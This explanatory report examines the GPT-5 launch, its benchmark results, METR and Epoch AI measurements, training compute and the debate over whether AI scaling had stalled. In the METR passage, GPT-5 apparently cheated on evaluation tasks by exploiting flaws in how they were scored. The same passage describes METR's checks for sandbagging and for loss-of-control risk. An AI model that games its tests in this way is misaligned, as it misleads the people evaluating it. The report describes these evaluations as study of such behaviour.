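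OpenAI reported one result relevant to its charter's definition of AGI, which refers to "highly autonomous" systems and economically valuable work. On an internal test of tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering, GPT-5 with reasoning matched or outperformed experts in roughly half the cases. But the test measured performance on tasks that someone had already defined and assigned, not the autonomy in the charter's definition. The announcement did not include the test itself, so readers could not judge how closely the tasks resembled people's jobs.

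Most of the presentation was about usefulness. During the livestream, Altman posted that how useful the model would be mattered more than "evals", the industry's word for benchmark tests. Mowshowitz took the pitch to mean that GPT-5 was not much smarter but would help people with everyday chores. He had noticed that Altman tends to play down releases that beat expectations and talk up those that don't.

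Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who works on synthetic data (training material that models produce), said that the methods used to train GPT-5 foreshadowed "a recursive self-improvement loop", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Steven Adler, who comments on AI safety, was surprised that the company had approved the phrase, because under OpenAI's own safety rules, self-improvement above a certain speed is a critical risk that would require it to halt development. Adler did not think Bubeck was describing a fast loop, or one that already existed. Mowshowitz suspected the claim was mostly hype.

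### The faults of the rollout

Some of the charts in the livestream were wrong. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) noted that the bar for 69.1% was as tall as the one for 30.8%, and that the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. In a chart about deception, the bar labelled 50.0 was shorter than the one labelled 47.4. A viewer quoted by Mowshowitz worked out that the 50.0 should have been about 17, in which case OpenAI had made its own model look more deceptive than it was. Altman blamed tired staff working late and said the figures in the written announcement were correct, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*.

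The demonstrations had mistakes too. Just after OpenAI's presenters said GPT-5 made things up much less often, the model explained how aircraft wings produce lift and repeated the well-known error that air flowing over a wing has to speed up to rejoin the air flowing underneath. A small game GPT-5 had written let the player jump in mid-air indefinitely. Mowshowitz thought such carelessness was a bad sign in a company that expects to manage far more dangerous systems one day. That is a reasonable worry about OpenAI, but a badly drawn chart is not evidence about the model's abilities.

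Subscribers also had less access to reasoning than before. Plus users could still select the thinking model manually, but at first only for 200 messages a week. OpenAI did not tell them this limit was temporary. It doubled the limit once the rollout was complete, then raised it to 3,000, more than Mowshowitz had ever used in a week. Until then, the limit and a broken router kept many subscribers from using reasoning, the best part of what they were paying for.

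Meanwhile, screenshots of GPT-5's errors were spreading. One showed it failing to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. In others that Field lists, GPT-5 insisted that "blueberry" contains three b's, and a map of the United States included states called "New Jefst" and "Krizona". The map is weak evidence against GPT-5, because the model did not produce images. Willison notes that OpenAI still used separate models for that. Marcus did not accept this excuse for a product that was supposed to be "tantamount to AGI". Altman had told reporters that it was not AGI, but he had also called it an expert in anything. A customer who asks one product for a map can hardly know which model drew it.

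Traders on the prediction market Polymarket reacted even faster than reviewers. According to Marcus, the market's estimate of the chance that OpenAI would have the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. The bet was about OpenAI's position against its rivals, so a trader could think another company was about to overtake it and still expect AGI very soon.

### The backlash over GPT-4o

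OpenAI upset people most by deliberately replacing GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 on launch day, without warning, for people signed in to ChatGPT. But according to its page for business customers, also titled *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), Team customers could keep using the old models for 60 days and Enterprise administrators could switch them back on. OpenAI had evidently foreseen that companies would need time to adjust but had not expected the same of everyone else.

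The result was the largest user backlash in the company's history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* reports that more than 4,000 people had signed a petition for GPT-4o's return within days. Many of the protesters missed GPT-4o's manner and did not claim it was cleverer. Field describes people who had used it for emotional support and now found ChatGPT austere and distant. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* discusses how users with no delusions about AI can still become strongly attached to a model.

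OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to flatter users and agree with whatever they say. Earlier in 2025 it had released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it. On prompts designed to elicit sycophantic replies, the share of such answers fell from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. It also promised that ChatGPT would now feel like "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence", but some users found it less like a friend than before.

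On 8 August, the day after the launch, Altman offered GPT-4o back to Plus subscribers but not to free users. In *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, Roytburg (2025) attributes the reversal to the backlash over GPT-5's colder persona. Altman later conceded that the company had handled the rollout badly. The protest drew 4,000 signatures, fewer than one for every 100,000 weekly users. Traffic from developers roughly doubled in the first 24 hours after the launch.

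Some people had practical reasons to want the older models, having built habits around them or preferring their writing. But a campaign to restore a less capable model cannot show that AI has stopped becoming more capable. If anything, it showed that a company could lose its customers' affection by making a model more accurate and candid.

### What reviewers thought of the model itself

Marcus was among the harshest reviewers, calling GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He had expected OpenAI to save the name for something remarkable. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been widely seen as a radical advance, he wrote, but GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released the month before. His review was less dismissive than its title. After about an hour of testing, he called GPT-5 "not a terrible model" and said it had answered several of his first questions correctly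 and failed badly only when he turned to images. He also argued that scaling could not lead to AGI. An hour's testing could not support so broad a claim, but he had been making it for years on other grounds.

Field, writing for the technology site The Verge, found the advances mostly incremental, with the main gains in cost and speed. She preferred GPT-4o's wedding toast to GPT-5's in OpenAI's own side-by-side comparison. The exception was programming, where GPT-5 led a popular ranking of models and she managed to build simple projects with it, though a puzzle game came out full of glitches. She also thought that modest improvements in programming and reliability might earn OpenAI more money than a spectacular model would. An AI researcher quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) said the model was an improvement but a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting", a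 distinction that many reviews blurred.

Wildeford had a similar view of the model but was more cheerful about it. Experts he trusted were unimpressed. The mathematician Daniel Litt did not notice an improvement in mathematical work, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson did not find GPT-5 good at predicting elections. But Wildeford thought it was the best ChatGPT yet for ordinary users, because it was faster and easier to use and made fewer things up. Understanding AI's *Is GPT-5 a phenomenal success* likewise treats it as a new product more than a new model, without the breakthrough its name implied.

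Mowshowitz was one of the few to judge each version separately. He found GPT-5 pro a substantial upgrade over o3-pro, and GPT-5 thinking a substantial upgrade over o3, mainly because it invented fewer facts and wrote better. He thought the fast model was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality, and that the automatic mode was a poor product for paying users because they still had to pick the right model by hand. In a later post, he argued that many people had underrated GPT-5 because they tried the fast model instead of the thinking one, but he did not attribute all of the disappointment to that mistake. He wrote that even at its best, GPT-5 was not a large increase in basic intelligence.

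OpenAI's figures on reliability fit this account. It reported that the thinking model's answers to typical ChatGPT questions were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than o3's. In another test, researchers removed the images from questions about images. o3 confidently described the missing pictures 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Such gains matter a great deal to people who rely on the answers, but they are hard to notice in an afternoon. Willison had used GPT-5 for two weeks before the release and had not noticed any factual errors. He said the same had recently been true of o3 and Claude 4, partly because he tends to avoid questions that models often get wrong.

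The warmest reviews came from people with early access. Mollick called GPT-5 "a big deal". When he asked it to do something dramatic to prove it, the model wrote a paragraph in which the first letters of the sentences spelled "This is a big deal" and each sentence was one word longer than the last. He then asked for a program for designing concrete buildings and kept typing versions of "make it better". GPT-5 added traffic, neon lights and a way to save the results, none of which he had requested. He never looked at the code. When errors appeared, he pasted in the error message and the model fixed them. Earlier models had often got stuck, with each repair causing a new fault.

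*GPT-5 Review* (2025), written by programmers who had tested the model in several coding tools, went further. One of them described it as "the closest to AGI we've ever been" and exceptional at software engineering, from building a complex app in one attempt to solving difficult problems across a very large codebase. The AGI claim is weaker than it sounds, because it would be true of any model that was the best so far. Other developers disputed even the praise for its programming, and some posted examples in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better from a single prompt.

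Two things probably explain much of the gap between these reviews and the public's reaction. First, OpenAI chose who got early access, and Wildeford complained that many of the people it chose would praise any model. Some early testers were measured, though. Willison made GPT-5 his favourite model but wrote that it did not feel like "a dramatic leap ahead". Second, the reviewers were often using a better model than the public got. Mollick preferred the thinking model and trusted the weaker ones much less. Programmers using OpenAI's developer service got the reasoning model directly, without a router, while a free user who typed a riddle into ChatGPT on launch day was testing a different model that was also called GPT-5.

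The other complaint, which even friendly reviewers largely accepted, was that GPT-5 was only moderately more capable than OpenAI's best existing model. *How GPT-5 surprised me*, a column reprinted in the Oman Observer, described it as a leap in what an AI model felt like to use but acknowledged that it had only nudged the frontier forward. GPT-5 came out four months after o3 and 29 months after GPT-4, so reviewers who compared it with o3 were judging much less time's progress than those who compared it with GPT-4. A modest gain over o3 would be a reason for later AGI forecasts only if it was small for four months of progress, and first impressions are a poor way to judge that.

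## Whether GPT-5 fell below the trend of AI progress

GPT-5 was close to the trend set by earlier models on the two scales best suited to comparing models over several years. It was far ahead of GPT-4 and slightly ahead of o3. These measurements are fairly clear evidence that GPT-5 was normal progress for the four months since o3, which first impressions could not show. OpenAI made this progress without the enormous training run that many people expected from the name.

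### GPT-5's test scores

Most of the 2025 scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), which compares GPT-5 with o3 and with GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from April 2025. Most of the rivals' scores, and the best scores since, come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4.1 | A rival in August 2025 | Best score by late 2026 |
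|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% | Claude Opus 4.1: 74.5% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.6% | 88.9% | 46.4% | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 85.7% | 83.3% | 66.3% | Grok 4: 87% | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 24.8% | 20.2% | 5.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 22% | 55% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 9.9% | – | – | Grok 4: 16% | 96% |

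When GPT-5 came out, it ranked first among the 136 models that Epoch AI tracked. Newer models have long since beaten all of its results, and it now ranks 71st of 242.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of what is wrong, and has to write a change that fixes it. OpenAI left out 23 problems because they did not run reliably on its systems. It tested o3 on the same 477, so the two models' scores can be compared fairly, and GPT-5's is almost six points higher. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-5 also beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, but the lead is only 0.4 points. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 omitted problems, its score would have been 71.5%.

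AIME is an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students. The 2025 edition had 30 problems, so GPT-5's lead of 5.7 points over o3 amounts to fewer than two problems, but it also means that GPT-5 made about half as many mistakes. The gain can look small or large because o3 had already scored 89%, which makes AIME a poor guide to the size of the advance. FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, left more room for improvement, and GPT-5 scored 26.3% on it, compared with 15.8% for o3.

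GPT-5's gains over o3 were uneven. In a test that simulates customer service at a telephone company, the model has to use software tools while the customer also changes settings. GPT-5 scored 96.7% and o3 scored 58.2%, a result OpenAI featured in its announcement. Further down the page, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 62.6% on the airline version of the test, below o3's 64.8%.

Much of GPT-5's improvement in factual reliability came from fixing a fault that o3 had and GPT-4.1, another earlier model, did not. On one set of open-ended questions, OpenAI found that 23.5% of o3's factual claims were wrong, against 6.7% of GPT-4.1's and 2.8% of GPT-5's. On two other sets, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, and o3 was several times worse than either. GPT-5 was still a real advance, because it reasoned as well as o3 without making up as much.

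GPT-5 was also more efficient than o3. On SWE-bench Verified, it wrote 22% fewer tokens and made 45% fewer tool calls. OpenAI reported that it outperformed o3 across several kinds of task with 50–80% fewer tokens. Benchmark tables usually leave out efficiency, though it makes a model cheaper and faster to use.

GPT-5's weakest prominent result was on ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzle makers' technical report, the tasks assume only basic knowledge that children usually acquire before the age of four. They are meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, where memorised facts help little. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 solved 9.9% at $0.73 per task, while xAI's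 Grok 4 solved about 16% at $2 to $4. On the easier first version, GPT-5 solved 65.7% and Grok 4 about 68%, and GPT-5 cost half as much. OpenAI was behind xAI on this kind of reasoning, but GPT-5 still improved on o3-pro, OpenAI's best earlier model in Epoch AI's comparison, which solved only 5% of ARC-AGI-2.

### METR's evaluation

METR tested GPT-5 before its release, mainly to find out whether the model could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. It concluded that modestly improved versions of GPT-5 were unlikely to create such a risk, either by automating AI research or by running and spreading without human control. METR also estimated GPT-5's time horizon, using its usual suite of 170 tasks.

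GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 26 minutes. METR's 95% range for the 50% horizon is wide, from 68 to 281 minutes, and the estimates for Claude Opus 4.1 (114 minutes) and Grok 4 (109 minutes) fall well within it. But most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which tends to raise or lower every model's horizon together, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the overlapping ranges suggest.

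Cheating and faulty tasks could have distorted the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored. METR counts clear cases as failures. Based on the same review and written assurances from OpenAI, METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not hiding its abilities. When METR later removed seven of the faulty tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by about 28%, to roughly three hours.

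To compare GPT-5 with the trend, start from o3, which came out 113 days earlier and had a horizon of 94 minutes on the same tasks. With the long-run doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues had estimated, the expected horizon is

94 × 2^(113/207) ≈ 137 minutes

which is exactly what METR measured. A close match like this owes something to luck. Kwa and colleagues gave o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, and from that starting point the expected figure would be 161. Horizons had also been growing faster since the start of 2024, doubling about every 109 days on this suite. At that pace, GPT-5 should have reached about 193 minutes. So GPT-5 was on the long-run trend but below the steeper recent one, though not by more than the margin of error. Anyone who had counted on the pace of 2024 continuing had some reason to be disappointed.

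METR's original evaluation had, if anything, underestimated GPT-5. In January 2026, METR released a larger suite with twice as many long tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, with a range of 117 to 480, and o3's to 121. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 77% longer than that of o3, released less than four months earlier. That gain is close to what the new suite's doubling time since 2023, 131 days, would predict. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it had fitted its curves, and Epoch AI now lists GPT-5's horizon as 203 minutes.

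Staying on trend in these tests does not show that models are on course to do people's jobs. METR found that models able to solve hour-long programming problems could still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

METR's scale covers mostly software. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into one number for each model. For every benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's place on the index to its expected score. In simplified form,

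expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, a sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it. Because many models have taken several benchmarks each, Epoch AI can place old and new models on one scale even when no single test suits both.

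Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-4 scores 126.2, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, Grok 4 scores 146.9 and o3 scores 147.1.

Epoch AI has also fitted a straight line to the models that have set new records since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The line rises by 14 points a year and was at 150.07 on the day OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored less than a tenth of a point below it. The line was fitted to 13 models, including GPT-5 and several released later, so it isn't a prediction made in advance. But the later models have kept up the earlier pace, which they would not have done if GPT-5 had begun a slowdown. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, half a point above the line.

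The index also helps explain why GPT-5 seemed like a small step. The trend line rose by about 4.4 points in the 113 days between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, but GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points higher than o3, because o3 had come out about 1.4 points above the line. Some of the progress expected by the summer had already come with o3 in April.

Earlier, non-reasoning models had improved by only about six points a year. At that pace, the best model in August 2025 would have scored about 138, 12 points below GPT-5. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures of capability it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. So anyone who called GPT-5 below trend in August 2025 needed to say which trend, because it was far above the slower trend that most people had in mind when they first heard the name "GPT-5".

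### GPT-4 and o3 as baselines

Altman predicted in March 2024 that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Both scales offer a rough test of that prediction, using METR's original time horizons.

| Step | Months between releases | Growth in 50% time horizon | Gain on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 36-fold | about 21 points, from a 2022 version of GPT-3 |
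| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 25-fold | 24 points |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 25 | 17-fold | 21 points |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 4 | 1.5-fold | 3 points |

Epoch AI considers the first two horizon gains consistent with the long-term trend. The earlier gain was 5.2 doublings and the later one 4.7, but GPT-5 followed GPT-4 sooner than GPT-4 had followed GPT-3. The horizon therefore doubled about every 197 days in the earlier period and every 187 days in the later one. GPT-5 would compare even better under METR's re-estimates, which put the original GPT-4's horizon at only 3.5 minutes and so make the later gain about 60-fold.

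The index figure for GPT-3 is much less certain. It is for InstructGPT, a January 2022 version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and Epoch AI gives it a range of 80 to 112 points because few of the benchmarks cover models that old. The original 2020 model would probably have scored lower, which would make the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 larger.

Altman's prediction was therefore roughly right by these measures, but early testers found the step clearly smaller than the previous one. One likely reason for the difference is that benchmarks consist largely of programming, mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning improves models most. A tester who compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ordinary conversation or writing would have seen less of the gain. Nguyen and Fithian's finding is also relevant, because a good part of the growth in horizons after GPT-4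 came in a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

In another comparison, Epoch AI used benchmarks that were prominent in each period and found dramatic improvements both times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI deliberately chose tests on which the older model had struggled, and such tests leave the most room for a large gain. It had little choice, because the tests that GPT-3 could attempt had become too easy for newer models. By 2025, o3 scored 93% on a widely used exam of general knowledge, and o4-mini scored 99% on a set of short programming exercises.

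On either scale, o3 had already given paying users about seven-eighths of the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 before August. A free user who had used only GPT-4o could in principle have noticed nearly all of the advance at once, but only if the router sent their question to the reasoning model.

Forecasters need to know the rate of progress rather than the size of one step. Over both 29 months and four months, progress to GPT-5 roughly matched the rate METR had already measured, so forecasters who relied on METR's long-run trend had no reason to change their forecasts.

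### How much computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-5

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less computing power for its final training run than GPT-4.5 had, the first time a GPT model had used less than its immediate predecessor. Many people drew conclusions about scaling from GPT-5, but those conclusions depend on OpenAI having scaled the model up.

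OpenAI has not published its training compute figures. Epoch AI estimates that training took around 6 × 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) for GPT-5 and 2.1 × 10^25 for the original GPT-4. The GPT-5 figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may have used between about the same compute as GPT-4 and ten times as much. Even the top of that range is far below the old pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that a GPT-5 built on that pattern would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone, roughly 17 times Epoch AI's central estimate.

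Altman's own rule, that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, shows how little of the improvement could have come from a bigger training run. If a hundredfold increase makes a full step, then a threefold increase makes

log 3 / log 100 ≈ 0.24

or about a quarter of one. GPT-5's benchmark results amount to roughly a whole step, so most of the improvement must have come from better methods and from longer thinking when the model answers.

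Epoch AI's explanation starts with developers' spending on computing power. Until recently, they typically spent about a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. If the two cost $200 million and $2 million, tripling pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add only $4 million. After the techniques behind reasoning models appeared in 2024, tripling post-training improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that the new techniques let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In the example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would match the performance of the original $202 million.

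These techniques let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with a cheaper training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time and the spare computing power. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and carefully made practice problems, and each experiment takes more computing power on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release soon, because Anthropic was ahead in programming and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI is less sure that the cost of running a larger model also mattered, because a company can train a small, cheap model to imitate a large one.

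The claim that GPT-5 used less computing power than GPT-4.5 applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was still scaling, but it was putting the extra resources into something other than one large pretraining run.

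### Whether GPT-5 showed that larger pretraining had stopped paying

GPT-5's performance, whether brilliant or disappointing, could not show whether larger pretraining improves models. Testing that would require increasing pretraining while keeping the rest of the training the same, but OpenAI probably used less pretraining for GPT-5 and changed the rest.

GPT-4.5 was closer to a real test of larger pretraining. On Epoch AI's index, it beat the last 2024 version of GPT-4o by eight points and was about two points above the trend line for non-reasoning models. Larger pretraining therefore still produced a better model, but it was a very expensive way to get one. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released a month earlier, scored two points higher, and OpenAI's own much cheaper GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5 within seven weeks. GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million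 output tokens, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputing, calls GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", partly because Altman supposedly stopped talking about imminent superintelligence soon afterwards. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statements, which were putting more emphasis on superintelligence by July 2025. Lockwood's conclusion about scaling laws also goes further than the scores support, because those laws predict steady but shrinking gains from more computing power, and GPT-4.5 did bring a gain. People had expected the gain to be worth its price, and it was not. Transformer quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster".

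Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times GPT-5's total, and with far more reinforcement learning than earlier models had received. Grok 4 scored higher than GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2 but three points lower on the index, and it had a shorter time horizon. The two companies' data and methods differ too much for a clean comparison, but a much larger training run did not guarantee a better model.

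OpenAI knew more about GPT-4.5 than anyone outside the company and had every commercial reason to make GPT-5 impressive, so its decision to put additional money into post-training is still good evidence that pretraining offered worse value in 2025. The decision does not show that pretraining had stopped working, since a company would make the same choice if pretraining worked as well as ever and something else had just begun to work much better for the same money. The Information reported that some pretraining improvements had failed on larger models, which does point to a real obstacle, although changes that fail at one size may need only more engineering.

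OpenAI's choice to improve GPT-5 through post-training rather than a much larger training run matters more for AGI timelines than the model's scores. Some forecasts assumed that each generation would bring another hundredfold increase in training compute, and GPT-5 was evidence that such increases were arriving late. It was less of a problem for forecasts that extended the trend in measured abilities, but those depended on whether the gains from post-training would last. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of the cost of pretraining would match it after eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore thought in September 2025 that developers could rely on this approach for little more than another year, and that GPT-6 would probably need a larger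 training run than GPT-4.5.

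## The argument over whether AI progress had stalled

METR's estimate showed within days that GPT-5 was on the long-run trend, but the public argument that August was mostly about OpenAI's strategy of making language models bigger. The company had spent years and billions of dollars on this, and many people took GPT-5 as a sign that it had stopped working. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, argued this in his newsletter two days after the launch and in the New York Times on 3 September. The computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar case in the New Yorker.

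Their argument has four steps. First, AI companies expected to reach AGI by scaling, which means training ever larger models on ever more data. Second, GPT-5 was the test of that expectation. Third, it improved only a little on earlier models. Fourth, nobody has another method that is known to work, so AGI is not near. People often leave out the premise about other methods, but a failure of scaling would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive if a different method were about to succeed.

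### Scaling as the route to AGI

In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport traces the belief in scaling to a paper that OpenAI researchers published in January 2020. The researchers found that language models kept improving as they grew, though many specialists had thought that models above a certain size would start memorising their training text. GPT-3 seemed to confirm this finding a few months later.

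Newport describes the law they found as an aggressive curve shaped like a hockey stick, but it bends the other way. It concerns the error a model makes in predicting text, L, which falls as training compute, C, rises:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Cutting the remaining error by another 11% takes another tenfold increase in compute. Diminishing returns were part of the law from the start, so they don't show that it has broken. Newport's stronger point is that the researchers admitted, in an appendix called "Caveats", that they had no solid theory of why the law held. The law also doesn't specify what a model can do at a given level of error.

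In a radio interview carried by NSPR (2025), Newport went further, saying that making models bigger "has stopped working across the board". GPT-4.5 is evidence against this because it was better than its smaller predecessor, though not by enough to justify its price.

Companies had also stopped relying on size alone, as Newport acknowledges. He compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and says "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari". He thinks the newer gains are narrow, unlike the broad advances that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4. But his comparison holds only if post-training cannot add much to what a model can do, which was the point in dispute. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking had produced the largest jump since GPT-4, at least on problems with checkable answers.

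In *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, Marcus (2025) proposes a more ambitious alternative: systems that keep an explicit model of the world, start with some built-in concepts such as time and causality, and combine neural networks with older, rule-based methods (an approach called neurosymbolic AI). He adds that Amazon and Google DeepMind were already building such hybrids and that OpenAI seemed to be quietly doing some of this work. If so, his case against pure scaling could be entirely right without implying that AGI is far off, because the companies were already trying the methods he recommends.

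### GPT-5 as the test

The most prominent news article on whether AI progress had stalled was the Financial Times's *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025). In it, Marcus called GPT-5 the "central icon of the entire approach of scaling to get to AGI" and said that it hadn't worked.

The obvious reply is that OpenAI had not scaled GPT-5 up very much. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* describes the model as a refinement that would once have been called something like GPT-4.5. OpenAI had taught people to expect a much bigger model with each new whole number, but GPT-5 was not one. Mowshowitz likewise complained that people were judging GPT-5 as if it had used far more computing power than it did. Epoch AI's later estimates support both accounts.

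Marcus did not mention this in the New York Times, where he wrote that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". When critics raised it on X, he answered that GPT-5 was surely bigger than GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had chosen not to scale it up, the company must have known that returns were diminishing. The second answer is a good one, but the evidence for it is Orion, the model OpenAI had meant to call GPT-5, which is why Newport builds his account around it. In that version of the argument, scaling was tested in February 2025, when OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. Anyone who had followed the story already knew the result, so the release of GPT-5 in August should have changed their mind very little.

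Other companies had also tried scaling up training. Marcus says that xAI gave Grok 4 a hundred times as much training as Grok 2 and got a model that was only moderately better. Newport says instead that xAI relied on scaling through Grok 3, which it trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, then turned to post-training for Grok 4 because Grok 3 had not clearly beaten its rivals. Grok 3 is therefore a better example than Grok 4 of disappointing results from large-scale pretraining.

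Some of the shock in August also came from the name GPT-5. Marcus listed his expectations of that name as the prediction he had got most wrong.

### The size of the gain

Marcus and Newport relied less on test scores than on how the models struck people. "You didn't need a bar chart to recognize that GPT-4 had leaped ahead," Newport wrote. Early testers had also found GPT-5 a less obvious leap than GPT-4, so the impression was real. The replies concern how much such an impression shows about AI progress.

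Mowshowitz called GPT-5 a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment", comparing it with the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. He thought R1 was a good model but well behind the best American ones. People nevertheless concluded that China had caught up, because they had heard that R1 cost only six million dollars to train, because the app was pleasant to use and showed the model's reasoning, and because the timing was perfect. With GPT-5, he argued, people overestimated what the model had cost, found a broken router and tight usage limits on their first day, and had already seen the most impressive recent advances under other names.

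The comparison explains how so many people could misjudge a model at once, but Mowshowitz needed the measurements to show that they did. He also took investors' muted reaction to GPT-5, after their panic over DeepSeek, as a hint that people had misjudged it. This is weak support, because Heikkilä and colleagues found that investors cared more about ChatGPT's runaway growth than about imminent AGI, so share prices might not have moved even if AGI had become less likely.

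In Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that people compared GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. ChatGPT had launched on a model nearly a year behind what OpenAI could build. Once competitors began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them, no single release could stand out as GPT-4 had.

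New Scientist had reported that GPT-5's gains were smaller than GPT-4's on many benchmarks. Lovely also asked the magazine which benchmarks it meant, and its reporter named two. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%. GPT-5 gained far fewer points than GPT-4 had, but it could have gained at most 33. It made the larger proportional cut in failures, failing a fifth as many problems as GPT-4, which had failed a third as many as GPT-3. The other benchmark, a test of general knowledge, also left little room for improvement, since GPT-4 had already scored 86%.

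Mowshowitz argued that something similar happens to ordinary users. Many everyday questions have a correct answer that a fairly good model already gives, so a smarter one can only give the same answer. People who don't program or do mathematics may therefore see little improvement even while the models are improving quickly.

The critics' best evidence came from METR itself, which reported in August 2025 that AI agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus took this as proof that models do much better on benchmarks than in practice. That gap was real, but the finding covers only one point in time, so it does not show that progress had slowed unless the gap was also widening.

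### The failures that remained

Marcus had an objection that did not depend on GPT-5's scores. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks do badly on problems unlike those they were trained on, a difficulty known as distribution shift. In his newsletter he called a new study from Arizona State University worse news for the industry than GPT-5. Researchers there concluded that step-by-step reasoning in language models is "a brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training data. Newport cites the same study, along with one in which Apple researchers found that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero once puzzles became complex enough.

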